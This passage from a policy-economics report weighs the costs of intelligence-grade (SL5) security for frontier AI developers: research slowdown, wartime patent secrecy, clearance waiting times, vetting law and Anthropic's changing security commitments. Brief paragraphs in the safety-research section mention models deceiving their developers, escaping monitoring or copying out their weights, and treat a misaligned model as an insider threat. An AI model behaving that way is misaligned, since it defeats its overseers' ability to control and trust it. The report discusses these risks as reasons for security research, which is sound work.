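The same reasoning applies to an AI developer. Slower researchers may delay it only a little when it is waiting for chips or electricity, but they delay it a lot when it is short of ideas. The comparison is too favorable to SL5 in one respect, though, because Groves had most of the experts working on his project, while each AI developer employs only some of the field's best people and competes with other developers.

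Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, relied on vetting so that it could have far fewer compartments than its wartime predecessor at Bletchley Park, according to the blog SIGINT Historian (2022). Staff still could not walk into another office and demand to read its reports, and especially sensitive material had extra protection. But the agency did not put artificial barriers between people who needed to share knowledge. An AI developer might likewise recover some speed by vetting its researchers more thoroughly and then letting them talk more freely, although vetting delays hiring.

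### What secrecy orders did to wartime inventions

The economist Daniel Gross has measured the harm from secrecy more carefully than anyone in the Manhattan Project dispute could. *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross 2022) examines orders by which the US Patent Office withheld patents and forbade applicants to disclose their inventions. The office issued about 11,200 of these orders during the Second World War, covering roughly one application in 25, in many technologies including radar, cryptography and synthetic rubber.

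Gross relied on the way the secrecy program ended. On November 30, 1945, the office lifted almost all the remaining orders at once, so an invention filed in 1940 could have spent five years in secrecy, while one filed in mid-1945 spent only months. A simple comparison of secret and open patents would be misleading, because officials chose important inventions for secrecy, and later inventors cite important inventions more often anyway.

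For each filing year, Gross compared secret patents with open ones of the same technical class, then measured how the difference changed:

effect of shorter secrecy = (secret − open, filed in 1945) − (secret − open, filed in 1940).

Among firms outside the government's wartime research program, secret patents filed in 1945 were nearly 15 percent more likely to receive a later citation than those filed in 1940. Gross found no such pattern for inventions that officials had considered for secrecy but left open, which makes it more likely that secrecy caused the difference. The missing citations would mainly have come from other firms' patents filed three or four years later. The gap then faded, so secrecy seems to have prevented a generation of follow-on work without permanently keeping the original ideas from other inventors.

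Firms that received secrecy orders at high rates also tended to stop patenting in the affected fields, and the effect lasted through 1960. It was strongest for small firms and for firms without a government customer. Gross cannot tell for certain whether the firms that received many orders invented less or only patented less.

The policy did keep information secret. New technical words from the titles of secret patents became much more common in books and other patents only after the secrecy orders ended in 1945.

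Most of this harm fell on outsiders who could not build on ideas they had never seen. The study is therefore useful for judging what a whole field loses through secrecy, but much less useful for judging how much an air gap slows the company working inside it. Frontier developers already keep many of their methods private, so stricter secrecy would take less from the field than the wartime orders did. Gross also notes that established firms can benefit when rivals lose access to their ideas, and a leading AI developer might too.

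Gross's result for government research contractors is closer to the SL5 case. These contractors could ask permission to share secret inventions with trusted suppliers, and he found that secrecy had no detectable effect on citations of their patents. This suggests that secrecy does less damage when the people who need an idea have access to it. But it is weak evidence about speed, because a delay of a few months in one laboratory would hardly affect citations collected over decades.

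### The missing evidence from classified software

No published study appears to measure how much more slowly programmers work on classified software projects than on other projects. Classified projects should be the best comparison for AI research under strict security, since their programmers also work in windowless rooms, without the internet, and under rules about what they may bring in.

The nearest figure to a measure of this slowdown is a cost estimate. Quist cites a claim that information security can account for up to half the total cost of a classified development project, but warns that nobody has quantified the indirect costs well. These include inefficient communication, work that people can do only in secure areas, and research that one team repeats because it cannot see another's results.

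The figure of "up to half" is far above the 0.5 to 2.3 percent that contractors' reported spending implied. Much of the gap may come from engineers' lost hours, which the contractor survey left out. If so, security budgets omit most of the cost of secrecy. The higher figure measures cost rather than time, and as an upper limit, it is a poor guide to the typical project. Still, it suggests that a 40 percent slowdown is not absurd as a bad case.

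### Safety research and the promise of AI agents

These rules may slow safety research more than capabilities research. Researchers can often test a new training method on small models before using it on a large one, but many safety questions concern only the newest model, such as whether it deceives its developers or tries to escape their monitoring. Studying these questions requires probing that model in many unplanned ways, which is difficult under an approval process. The limits on outgoing data also directly restrict research on a model's internal activity.

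The screening rules also create a problem for safety teams, which deliberately collect prompts that trick models into misbehaving and data that would corrupt them. Thiergart and colleagues treat this material as malicious code, so the filter would probably stop a safety team's test set. A reviewer could release it, or the developer could set up a separate route for such material, but an attacker could imitate whatever these exceptions let through.

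The rules also help safety research in some ways. They make it harder for outsiders to sabotage tests, and many of the same barriers would contain a model that tried to copy itself out. A team studying how to control an untrustworthy model needs an isolated environment anyway. On balance, the argument still seems right for research that needs broad access to the newest model, but weaker for work on small models or theory.

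AI agents working inside the air gap could recover part of the loss. An agent needs no escort, can draft the paperwork for an approval, and can advise a researcher who has fewer human colleagues to consult. Its experiments outside the enclaves also need not wait for full human review. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that the most capable model could save scarce bandwidth by sending out only a high-level plan, which less capable models would carry out on the wider network.

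But faster agents make any remaining human delay matter more. Suppose a task takes five days of work and one day of waiting for approval. The wait reduces the team to 83 percent of the speed it would otherwise have. If agents finish the work in half a day and approval still takes a day, the team completes the task in a day and a half, four times as fast as before. A rival with the same agents and no approval step finishes in half a day, so the secure team works at a third of its rival's speed.

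The developer could also let agents do the approvals, but this is risky when the code will run beside the model's own weights. Thiergart and colleagues count a misaligned model as a kind of insider threat. Ordinary software that checks machine-written proofs could safely take over some of the approvals. AI agents will therefore make research faster, but the developer will match the speed of less secure rivals only if it can also automate most of its checks.

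### From slower research to a smaller lead

A developer that works at 80 percent speed for 12 months makes 9.6 months of progress and loses 2.4 months of its lead. In general,

months lost = months under the rules × slowdown × share of work enclosed.

The last term matters because a developer can apply the rules to only some of its work. The table gives the loss over 12 months, assuming work not under the rules continues at full speed.

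| Slowdown of enclosed work | All work enclosed | Half enclosed | A quarter enclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 0.6 months | 0.3 months | 0.15 months |
| 20 percent | 2.4 months | 1.2 months | 0.6 months |
| 40 percent | 4.8 months | 2.4 months | 1.2 months |

How much these losses matter depends on how far ahead the developer is. One measure of that lead is the gap between closed models and open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka estimated in December 2026 that open-weight models trailed the best publicly available closed models by about three months.

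A developer that starts three months ahead and encloses all its work would keep 2.4 months of its lead after a year if enclosure slowed that work by 5 percent. At 20 percent, it would keep about 0.6 months. At 40 percent, it would lose the entire lead after seven and a half months and end the year 1.8 months behind. If it enclosed only a quarter of its work, it would end the year 1.8 months ahead even at a 40 percent slowdown.

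Three months is a rough measure of the lead because it compares public models, and either side may have better unreleased ones. Another closed developer may be much closer than three months. Theft could also erase the lead, so a developer with rivals has to weigh that risk against the slowdown from strict security.

The calculation may overstate the loss because it treats a 20 percent slowdown of researchers as a 20 percent slowdown of progress, although progress also depends on computing power. The newsletter AI Lab Watch suggests that making a company's staff ten times faster would make its overall progress only about three times faster. If the same relationship holds in reverse, progress varies roughly with researcher speed to the power 0.48, since 10 to that power is about 3. With researchers at 80 percent speed, the company would then lose about 1.2 months a year instead of 2.4. At 60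 percent speed, it would lose about 2.6 months instead of 4.8.

This conversion is no more reliable than the rough guess it is based on. Slowing researchers down may hurt more than speeding them up helps, because expensive chips sit idle when nobody has an experiment ready. The conversion also covers only researchers' time. If SL5 forces the developer to use older chips or train at a single site, the developer loses computing power too.

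A developer also loses time while it moves to the new system. Stopping research for one month during the move would reduce its lead as much as working at 80 percent speed for five months. If Karnofsky is right that a rushed move would slow development almost as much as a pause, preparing the buildings and practicing the new procedures in advance could save more time than any later improvement in the daily rules.

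If AI progress speeds itself up, a developer that security has set back by 2.4 months would stay 2.4 months behind, but each month of delay would mean more lost progress. By the time models do most AI research, those 2.4 months may contain more progress than a whole year does now.

Doing less of the work inside a secure enclave is probably the best way to limit the slowdown, but it sometimes helps less than one would infer from the table. If every new model has to finish its training in an enclave, a delay there holds up the whole release, even if that stage is a small share of the total work. A developer would have to keep that final stage fast and move exploratory work outside.

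Strict security seems more likely to slow the enclosed work by 20 to 40 percent, at least in the first year, than by 5 percent, because so many steps add waiting. If a quarter to a half of the work is enclosed, the developer loses 0.6 to 2.4 months a year, or a fifth to four-fifths of a three-month lead.

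## Vetting, clearances and the supply of researchers

The estimates of slower research assume that a developer keeps its researchers. A developer that adopts strict vetting could lose some of them, because the US government grants security clearances only to citizens, and many people who build frontier models are not. How much this matters depends on how many employees need the deepest vetting and whether a company can do that vetting itself.

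### How the government grants a clearance

A researcher cannot apply for a security clearance on her own, nor can her employer buy one. A government agency or an existing contractor must first sponsor the company on the basis of a contract that requires access to classified information. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) then clears the company's senior managers and examines who owns and controls the company, which may take a long time if it has large foreign investors. By the end of fiscal 2027, DCSA aims to finish 90 percent of these company reviews within 14 days.

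The company can then sponsor employees. Each fills in a long questionnaire, the SF-86, about past homes, jobs, relatives, foreign travel, debts, drug use and police records. Investigators check the answers against records and, for Top Secret, interview the applicant and people who know her. An adjudicator weighs the file against 13 national guidelines, two of which concern foreign influence and foreign preference. Foreign contacts and dual citizenship come up so often that RAND's guide for applicants has a separate set of questions on them, as it does for drugs, mental health and money.

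A favorable decision makes the researcher eligible, but she still sees a particular secret only if her work requires it. She needs further approval to see the most sensitive intelligence material. Automated checks flag new arrests or debts for as long as she holds the clearance. They have replaced the reinvestigations once done every few years, which the government retired at the end of June 2026, according to the official *Personnel Vetting QPR (FY26 Q3)* (2026).

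Naturalized and dual citizens can qualify for a clearance, though close relatives abroad may count against them. Non-citizens, including green card holders, can receive at most a Limited Access Authorization, which is reserved for rare cases when a government contract urgently needs a foreign specialist's skill and no suitable citizen is available. It goes no higher than Secret and excludes intelligence information. It also covers only what the United States could release to the holder's own country, so it would be nearly useless to a Chinese researcher.

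RAND designed SL5 to match the protection of closely held Top Secret material. A developer that used government clearances to reach SL5 would therefore exclude every non-citizen from the protected work.

### Waiting times and prices

An applicant from industry now waits about eight months for a Top Secret clearance. ClearanceJobs reports the latest DCSA figures, and ClearanceJobs (2026) reports the earlier ones for industry. *DCSA Processing Times*, a guide for hiring managers on the recruiting site ClearedJobs.Net, gives the government-wide figures.

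| Applicants | Top Secret | Secret |
|---|---|---|
| Industry, latest | 243 days | 197 days |
| Industry, first quarter of fiscal 2026 | 227 days | 156 days |
| Whole government, first quarter of fiscal 2026 | 205 days | 92 days |

The first-quarter industry figures cover only the fastest 90 percent of cases, and the latest ones presumably do too, so the slowest 10 percent take longer than these figures suggest.

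Of the 243 days, starting the case takes 20, the investigation 97 and adjudication 126. Because adjudication takes the longest, hiring more investigators would shorten the wait less than one might expect. In early 2026 DCSA's investigations were at their fastest since 2012, according to the same site's *What DCSA Actually Does*, but the total wait for industry has grown since then. The official goal for the most sensitive positions is 75 days. All these numbers may be unreliable, because GAO found in December 2025 that 86 percent of agencies' data on vetting times was inaccurate, a third of it by more than 20 percent.

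Some people can start work before their investigation is finished. Agencies take 23 days on average to make the preliminary decision that allows this for high-risk positions. Contractors' staff can receive similar temporary eligibility, but the government doesn't publish waiting times for it.

Investigations are cheap. DCSA will charge agencies outside the Defense Department $197 for the simplest check, Tier 1, in fiscal 2027, unchanged from fiscal 2026. DCSA's *Billing Rates & Resources* lists the Defense Department's 2026 prices, which include adjudication, as $338 for Tier 1 and $735 for Tier 2. Neither tier leads to a clearance. A Secret clearance requires Tier 3, and Top Secret requires Tier 5, whose interviews raise the price to several thousand dollars. Automated checks after the investigation cost DCSA's customers $91.80 per person a year. Contractors usually pay none of this, because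 the Defense Department covers the investigations of their staff.

Employers also pay more for people who already hold a clearance, because these workers can start at once. This premium is hard to isolate because cleared workers are concentrated in particular occupations and around Washington. The example below uses an assumed premium of 10 percent.

Government capacity is unlikely to be the obstacle. DCSA carried out about 142,800 Top Secret investigations in fiscal 2025, according to ClearanceJobs, so investigating a team of 500 would add about a third of one percent to that total.

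### How many AI researchers are not citizens

Frontier developers do not publish the citizenship of their staff, and every available dataset measures something slightly different. The most widely used figure comes from CSET, which found that roughly 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States were foreign-born or foreign-educated as of July 2023. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* relies on it. The figure overstates the share who are not citizens, because it includes immigrants who have since become citizens and Americans who studied abroad. It is also more than three years old and covers universities as well as companies.

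Visa records err in the other direction. Rahman (2026), in *Anthropic Warns Staff Visas Could Be ‘Targeted’ Under Trump*, reports that Anthropic had 219 approved beneficiaries of the H-1B, the main visa for skilled workers, between fiscal 2021 and 2026. That total includes staff who are not researchers and may include some people who have left, but it omits green-card holders, recent graduates on student visas and people on the visa for extraordinary ability. Reliance on the H-1B is growing. Business Today (2026) found that Anthropic's certified H-1B applications rose from 10 in the second quarter of 2025 to 59 a year later, and OpenAI's from 20 to 63. Some of that increase reflects how fast both companies were hiring.

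Future recruits are even less likely to be citizens. About seven in ten full-time graduate students in AI-related subjects at US universities are foreign, according to EIG's *H-1B Workers are Critical for AI Dominance*. China is the most important foreign source of researchers. Of those who published at leading AI conferences, 38 percent had taken their first degree in China, up from 29 percent five years earlier, according to MacroPolo's talent tracker, cited by Just Security. Again, where researchers took their first degree is only a rough guide to their citizenship.

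Non-citizens plausibly make up 25 to 55 percent of a frontier research team. If about a fifth of the people in CSET's 70 percent are US citizens, the share is 55 percent, and if nearly two-thirds are, it is 25 percent. The share at a particular company could fall outside this range.

### A team of 500

Suppose a developer requires a Top Secret clearance for all 500 people on its main research team. Assume that 80 percent of those who are citizens get one. Denials are uncommon, but some people will not want to apply and others will withdraw before the process ends.

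The example sets pay at $315,000, the median salary for a "Member of Technical Staff" in Anthropic's visa filings, as compiled in Ellis' *Anthropic, PBC*. These filings leave out stock, so the true cost is higher. The example also assumes that people waiting 243 days for a clearance lose only a quarter of their output, because they can do other work in the meantime. It assumes that 30 percent of those left without a clearance quit, and that replacing each one costs a year's salary.

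| | 25% non-citizens | 40% non-citizens | 55% non-citizens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens on the team | 375 | 300 | 225 |
| Cleared in the end | 300 | 240 | 180 |
| Left without a clearance | 200 | 260 | 320 |
| Lost output while waiting | $15.7 million | $12.6 million | $9.4 million |
| Replacing those who quit | $18.9 million | $24.6 million | $30.2 million |
| 10 percent pay premium, first year | $9.5 million | $7.6 million | $5.7 million |
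| **First-year cost** | **$44 million** | **$45 million** | **$45 million** |

If everyone waiting were completely idle, the lost output would be four times as large, or $50 million in the middle case. That is still small compared with the $2.1 billion to $8.2 billion cost of securing a large training site.

The totals are nearly identical partly by coincidence, given the assumptions, but they show why dollars are a poor measure here. The cost barely changes while the cleared share of the team falls from 60 percent to 36 percent, and losing access to half its researchers would hurt a developer much more than spending $45 million.

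Average salaries also understate the cost of losing top researchers. Fortune (2025) reported that some at OpenAI can earn more than $10 million a year, which suggests that the company values each of them more than 30 ordinary colleagues. If five such people were among the 78 who quit in the middle case, replacing them at a year's pay each would cost another $50 million, assuming equally good people were available.

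A developer's foreign staff can also lose access to its models without the developer adopting any clearance rule. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export license to give any foreign person access to two of its models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not screen its users by nationality, so it suspended both models worldwide, and its foreign employees lost access too. About two weeks later, a letter from the department let those employees use Mythos 5 again without a license, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The department lifted the controls on June 30. According to Just Security, The Information reported that officials had earlier considered barring foreign staff at American laboratories from frontier models altogether.

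Immigration policy adds to the uncertainty about the supply of researchers. *Trump's immigration policy is so harmful to talent that Anthropic mentioned it* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Anthropic's October 2026 filing for investors called talent "one of our most important advantages" and listed changes to immigration rules as a risk. The Trump administration has proposed a fee of $103,265 on certain H-1B petitions. If the fee applied to 100 new researchers, it would cost their employer about $10.3 million before any vetting began.

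### The Standard's five sensitivity levels

The SL5 Standard uses five private sensitivity levels, SenL-1 to SenL-5, in place of government clearances. The developer assigns a level to every position based on its access to the protected models and to critical security systems, and reviews the level each year.

| Level | Who holds it | Checks and monitoring | Obligations |
|---|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | Staff with ordinary company access at SenL-1, somewhat more at SenL-2 | Disclosure form, periodic criminal checks, account audits | Standard confidentiality agreement, acceptance of monitoring |
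| SenL-3 | Staff with intermediate access | Disclosure form, closer monitoring | Reporting foreign contacts, limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Staff with sensitive access who still need an escort in protected rooms | Adds verified interviews with the employee and her references | Advance notice of travel, agreement to two-person approvals |
| SenL-5 | Custodians of the weights | The same interviews, intensive monitoring of work on protected systems | Special custodian rules, restrictions after leaving the company |

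Each level adds obligations to those of the level below it. A separate framework document sets the exact boundaries of the middle levels. Most researchers on a frontier project would presumably be at SenL-3 or SenL-4.

Everyone completes a "Private SF-86", modeled on the government's form. The developer repeats the screening every 18 months at SenL-1 and every 13 months at SenL-5. It also repeats the screening when someone moves to a more sensitive job or when monitoring finds a warning sign. New staff may start before their checks are complete if other safeguards limit what they can do. The scheme has no citizenship rule, but Thiergart and colleagues have not settled how to apply an equivalent standard to people who have spent most of their lives abroad.

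They describe this as the closest a private company can feasibly come to clearances, and they doubt that it is enough. A company may use only sources that are lawfully open to it, so it cannot search intelligence files for an applicant's name or ask an allied service about her. Lying on the real SF-86 is a federal crime, while lying on a company's version usually risks only the job. Federal law also bars most private employers from using polygraphs, which several intelligence agencies require. Polygraphs are unreliable, though, so this may be the least important gap.

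Vetting is harder still because spies are rare. Suppose one of 500 employees works for a foreign service, and the screening catches 60 percent of such people while wrongly flagging 4 percent of honest ones. It will flag about 20 honest employees and has a 40 percent chance of missing the spy. These rates are invented, but with any realistic rates the company would investigate many innocent people and still could not be sure of the rest. The Standard requires two people for critical operations partly for this reason.

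The SL5 Task Force is therefore developing a second route, in which the government would investigate and judge staff in a developer's most sensitive roles. According to the Task Force's *Personnel Screening*, this would give the strongest assurance but might need new legal authority. A June 2026 presidential memorandum lists "assisting with personnel vetting" among the ways agencies may help willing AI companies. Just Security suggests that the government could keep the sensitive findings and send the company only a recommendation about access.

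### What employment law allows

A US company generally cannot reserve jobs for citizens unless a law or government contract requires it. The Immigration and Nationality Act forbids employers with four or more workers to reject or dismiss citizens, refugees, people with asylum or most green-card holders because of their citizenship status. Green-card holders lose this protection if they wait too long to apply for citizenship. A company may favor a citizen over a non-citizen only if the two are equally qualified.

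People on temporary visas do not have this protection. A company may ask all applicants whether they can legally work in the United States and whether they will need visa sponsorship, and it may reject those who need it. A developer could therefore lawfully stop hiring H-1B workers, but it would lose the researchers it most wants to keep.

The Act covers hiring and firing but does not mention daily duties. A company might therefore hire a green-card holder and deny her access to the model weights, though other civil-rights laws could still apply. The Civil Rights Act forbids discrimination by national origin, so the company cannot reject an American citizen because she was born in China. It can ask everyone about current ties to foreign governments, but asking only people with Chinese names would risk a lawsuit.

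Export rules do not justify a citizens-only policy either, because they treat green-card holders, refugees and people with asylum like citizens. The Justice Department sued SpaceX in 2023 for allegedly turning away refugees and people with asylum on export-control grounds, then dropped the case in 2025.

The Immigration and Nationality Act lets employers exclude non-citizens where a law, regulation, executive order or government contract requires citizenship. A developer that tightens its security voluntarily therefore has less freedom to exclude people than one under such a requirement.

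State law restricts background checks. California, where most frontier developers have their headquarters, requires an employer that hires an outside firm for an in-depth background report to explain the inquiry to the applicant, get written permission and let the applicant request a copy. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, an organization that works against economic espionage, told a Senate committee that these rules can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence, because companies don't want to show a suspected agent what they know about her. An article in Just Security proposes that Congress override these procedures for a narrow set of sensitive AI jobs. Thiergart and colleagues leave open how far a company can monitor its staff under California's privacy law and Illinois' law on biometric data.

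California also voids most agreements not to work for a competitor, so the Standard's restrictions on departing custodians would have to rely mainly on confidentiality or on paying people not to join rivals.

The vetting of nuclear power plant workers offers a model for avoiding some of these limits, and Nevo's essay for IFP names the Nuclear Regulatory Commission as a precedent. The Atomic Energy Act requires plant operators to fingerprint everyone who will enter sensitive areas without an escort and to obtain an FBI criminal-history check on each person. The commission's rules add checks of identity, employment, credit and character, a psychological assessment, and continuing observation by supervisors and colleagues. Separate rules require random drug and alcohol tests.

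The operator, a private company, decides whom to admit. It must tell anyone it refuses why, and let them seek an impartial review of the decision. The commission inspects the program. Workers do not need to be citizens or hold a security clearance. A similar law could give AI developers access to government records without excluding their foreign researchers, though a criminal-history check alone would reveal little about a person's ties to a foreign intelligence service.

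### A small custodial group

Some of the experts RAND interviewed in 2024 wanted to limit access to weights to a few dozen people at most. If only that group needs the top level of vetting, the shortage of researchers who can get a clearance largely disappears. Keeping two custodians in a protected room around the clock takes about ten employees, so five rooms would take about 50. Even in the worst case in the table, the company has 180 people who can get a clearance. The custodians can also be security engineers rather than leading researchers.

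A smaller group is also safer. If each person has an independent chance *p* of being a foreign agent, the chance of at least one agent among *n* people is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If *p*, the chance that any one person is an agent, is one in a thousand (a guess), a group of 500 has a 39 percent chance of including at least one agent, and a group of 50 has a 5 percent chance. If stealing the weights takes two agents, the chance that the group of 50 includes enough of them falls to about 0.1 percent. That last figure is too low, because a determined state could place two people on purpose, but a small group is still safer.

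Just Security recommends graded vetting. Most employees would undergo only checks of their legal status and government watch lists. Those who query unreleased models or test them for weapons-related abilities would answer questions about regular travel, business and contacts in countries of concern. Only the few who could move raw weights or disable safeguards would go through something like a clearance. Defense and semiconductor companies have long handled foreign staff this way, using written plans that set out who may see which controlled technology.

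Export controls would still close some jobs to some foreign researchers. Releasing controlled technology to a foreign person in the United States counts as an export to that person's country. Each license application covers one person, who must stay away from the controlled work until it is approved. Chinese nationals have no exception comparable to the one for citizens of partner countries, and US policy is to deny them licenses for military technical data. A developer may have to keep them off tests that try to extract weapons information from a model, but this affects only a small part of its research.

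The SL5 draft is not yet practical for a developer with only a small group of SenL-5 staff, because it lets only them enter protected rooms unescorted. If the other 450 people on the team all work at terminals in those rooms and one custodian can watch five of them, the developer needs 90 custodians on duty whenever the whole team is at work, and those custodians would have little time for anything else. Letting SenL-4 staff use ordinary terminals unescorted, while keeping the strict rule for rooms that hold the weights, would remove most of this escort work.

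Research ideas are a more serious problem than escorts, because many researchers know these ideas without ever touching a weight file. A group of 50 custodians cannot stop a colleague from explaining a training method to an outsider. Compartmentalization would help, but it slows research. A developer that wants to protect its methods as well as its weights therefore has to vet most of the team to some depth.

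This broader vetting gives a less strict rival an advantage. A researcher at SenL-4 must report her foreign contacts and travel plans and repeat her screening at least every 18 months. A competitor can offer the same salary without these requirements. Google DeepMind reportedly kept some researchers from joining rivals by paying them to do nothing for six to 12 months, and a developer could do the same for departing custodians. With 10 percent leaving each year, a year's paid leave at $315,000 each would cost $1.6 million a year for a group of 50 and $15.8 million for all 500.

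We can only guess how many people would leave over such rules. The Star's *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (2025) describes a study which found that most top Chinese researchers in the United States stayed despite years of political tension. This suggests that people will tolerate considerable suspicion to work at the frontier. But the study predates the June 2026 order, and it measured whether researchers left the country, which is a much bigger step than moving to a less intrusive company nearby. Reporting rules and interviews would probably lead to the loss of far fewer researchers than a citizenship rule, which would exclude a quarter to half of the team even if they were willing to accept scrutiny.

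## Whether racing developers would adopt it unprompted

Strict security would cost a developer billions of dollars, and the developer would also lose some of its staff and perhaps 0.6 to 2.4 months of its lead each year. Nevo expects companies to adopt too little of it, because weak security also harms outsiders and because the companies are racing each other. A few numbers are enough to work out when a company would adopt it anyway, and the leading developers' promises and actions give some idea of whether they would.

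### When a developer would act alone

Let *p* be the fall in the chance of a successful theft (*d* in the earlier example), *L* the developer's own loss from a theft, *H* the external harm (earlier *E*), *C* the cost of the security, and *R* the value of the ground lost to rivals that do not adopt it. Then:

- The developer acts alone if *pL* > *C* + *R*.
- It acts when the same rule binds its rivals if *pL* > *C*.
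- Society gains if *p*(*L* + *H*) > *C*.

The last condition does not include *R* because the ground one developer loses goes to another. Leaving it out is too generous if the other developer is careless or hostile.

Suppose the security lowers the yearly chance of theft by 10 percentage points and costs $3 billion a year, and that a developer adopting it alone loses $5 billion by falling behind its rivals. The 10 points are a guess. The $3 billion is within the range estimated earlier for a hypothetical developer that protects only a fifth of its new capacity, and the $5 billion is about five weeks of that developer's revenue.

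| Own loss from a theft (*L*) | Expected saving (*pL*) | Acts alone? (*pL* above $8 billion) | Acts if rivals must too? (*pL* above $3 billion) | What it takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | $2 billion | No | No | Public money or compulsion |
| $50 billion | $5 billion | No | Yes | A common rule |
| $100 billion | $10 billion | Yes | Yes | Nothing |

The thresholds are $30 billion and $80 billion. In the first row, society gains from the security only if a theft would do outsiders more than $10 billion of harm. In that case, a government could get the developer to adopt it by paying a little over $1 billion a year, provided a rule also required its rivals to adopt it. Without the rule, the government would have to pay more than $6 billion, because it would also be compensating the developer for falling behind.

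The developer in the middle row would sign a common rule and then be tempted to break it. This example assumes two such developers, with any ground one loses going to the other. If both adopt the security, each is $2 billion better off than if neither does. If one secretly keeps its cheaper security, it gains $5 billion of ground, and the honest one ends up $3 billion worse off than if neither had adopted it. An agreement among companies would therefore need inspection, because weak security is easy to hide when every company has good reasons not to describe its defenses.

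*L* matters more than any other number here, and it is hard to estimate. After a theft, a developer still has its model and loses only exclusive use of it. If open-weight models trail the developer's model by about three months, the theft gives commercial rivals a head start of roughly that length, and three months of the hypothetical developer's revenue is $12.5 billion. Even if the developer lost all of that revenue, it would be in the first row.

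Other considerations raise *L*. For a company worth $1 trillion, $80 billion is 8 percent of its value, and investors might well lower its valuation by that much after a public theft. A developer close to automating its own research could also lose a lead that was about to grow quickly. But a state that steals weights has strong reasons to keep the theft secret, and an undiscovered theft would not affect the share price. If these figures are roughly right, I think the first two rows are more realistic than the third.

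### How much of an expected loss is worth spending

The table treats security as all or nothing, but a company can also buy part of it. In *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (2002), the accounting scholars Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb worked out how much is worth buying. They assumed that each extra dollar reduces the chance of a breach by less than the one before.

In one version of their model, a firm starts with a chance *v* of a breach and spends *z* on security, which reduces the chance to *v*e^(−*az*), where *a* measures how well the spending works. The firm's net gain is

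*vL*(1 − e^(−*az*)) − *z*.

The gain is largest when the last dollar spent saves exactly one dollar, which happens at *z* = ln(*avL*) ÷ *a*. Writing *x* for *avL*, the best spending as a share of the expected loss *vL* is

ln(*x*) ÷ *x*,

and this never exceeds 1/e, or about 37 percent. A firm that expects to lose $10 billion should spend at most $3.7 billion on preventing the loss, and often much less.

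Suppose a developer faces a 20 percent chance of theft, which the security in the table would halve. It should spend at most $1.5 billion on that security if *L* is $20 billion, $3.7 billion if *L* is $50 billion, and $7.4 billion if *L* is $100 billion. As in the table, the $3 billion package is too expensive when *L* is $20 billion but affordable at the two higher values.

If the third developer counts the ground it loses to competitors as part of the cost, the full package costs it $8 billion, slightly over its limit. It would still gain $2 billion from the full package, but by Gordon and Loeb's reasoning it would gain more from a cheaper, partial one. So even a company with a lot to lose may stop short of SL5.

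The 37 percent limit depends on returns declining smoothly. Jan Willemson, in *On the Gordon & Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* (2006), constructed cases in which the best level of spending reaches 50 percent of the expected loss, and almost 100 percent under slightly looser assumptions. Intelligence-grade security may be such a case, since a radio shield with a gap in it or an air gap with one forgotten connection gives little protection. If most of the benefit arrives only with the last few measures, a developer should either adopt nearly all of them or not spend the money. The limit also counts only the firm's own loss, so it doesn't show how much a government should want the firm to spend.

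### Foreign rivals and careless neighbors

A US law removes only the part of *R* that comes from American rivals. If *F* is the part that comes from foreign ones, the developer's condition under the law becomes

*pL* > *C* + *F*.

The middle developer has $2 billion to spare, so a national rule is enough for it as long as foreign rivals account for less than $2 billion of the $5 billion. If they account for more, it would comply only because it was forced to or paid to.

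Most of the competitive pressure probably comes from other American companies at present. The leading ones are close together, while the best Chinese open-weight models are about three months behind. A rule that slowed every American developer equally would keep their order the same but reduce their lead over the Chinese models, by four-fifths in the worst case of the range given earlier. However, a foreign developer that received stolen weights would catch up at once, so foreign competition is a reason for security as well as against it. Which reason is stronger depends on how likely theft is.

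If two companies have similar models and only one protects its model well, a state can steal the other company's. The well-protected company avoids its own loss, but the external harm, *H*, still happens. Even a company that cares about *H* therefore has little reason to act alone to prevent it, but *H* is a strong argument for a rule that covers every company.

### What Anthropic promised and then changed

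Under these conditions, a company in the third row should already be buying protection against states. One in the middle row should do the cheaper parts, make the rest conditional on what its competitors do, and ask for a common rule. Anthropic's conduct is the best test, because it publicly promised the expensive part and later withdrew the promise.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, from May 2025, tied the security a model needed to what the model could do. It used the company's own scale, the AI Safety Levels (ASLs), whose numbers do not correspond to RAND's levels. A model able to do all the work of an entry-level researcher at the company needed ASL-3 security. A model able to speed up AI progress dramatically needed at least ASL-4, which meant protection against theft by state-level attackers. If Anthropic could not meet ASL-3 security for a model that required it, the company would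 pause the training of any equally capable model and, as a last resort, delete the weights.

ASL-3 leaves out the attackers that make security expensive. It covers criminal groups, corporate spies, terrorists and state programs that attack many targets at once. It excludes states that single out Anthropic, about ten other groups with resources comparable to those states, and employees who have, or can request, access to systems that process the weights. Anthropic widened the exclusion for employees in May 2025, the month it first put ASL-3 into force. Until then, the only insiders the policy excluded were highly sophisticated ones working for a state. Anthropic explained that the dangers that prompted ASL-3 do not depend much on stolen weights, since someone seeking help with a weapon would more likely trick the public model.

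Anthropic expected ASL-3 to require 5 to 10 percent of its employees to work on security or closely related tasks. At a hypothetical company of 5,000, that would be 250 to 500 people, who would cost $75 million to $150 million a year at $300,000 each. This is at most a twentieth of the $3 billion in the illustration.

Version 3.0, from February 2026, turned the promise about states into advice for the industry.

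| | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) | Version 3.4 (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security for models that dramatically speed up AI research | At least ASL-4, as a requirement | Roughly SL4, as a recommendation to all developers | As in 3.0 |
| Anthropic's own plan for that point | Meet the requirement | Research projects on extreme security; central records of all critical development work | As in 3.0 |
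| When Anthropic would delay its work | If it lacked the required ASL-3 security | If it had a clear lead, or if all close competitors were already safe | As in 3.0, and it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases |

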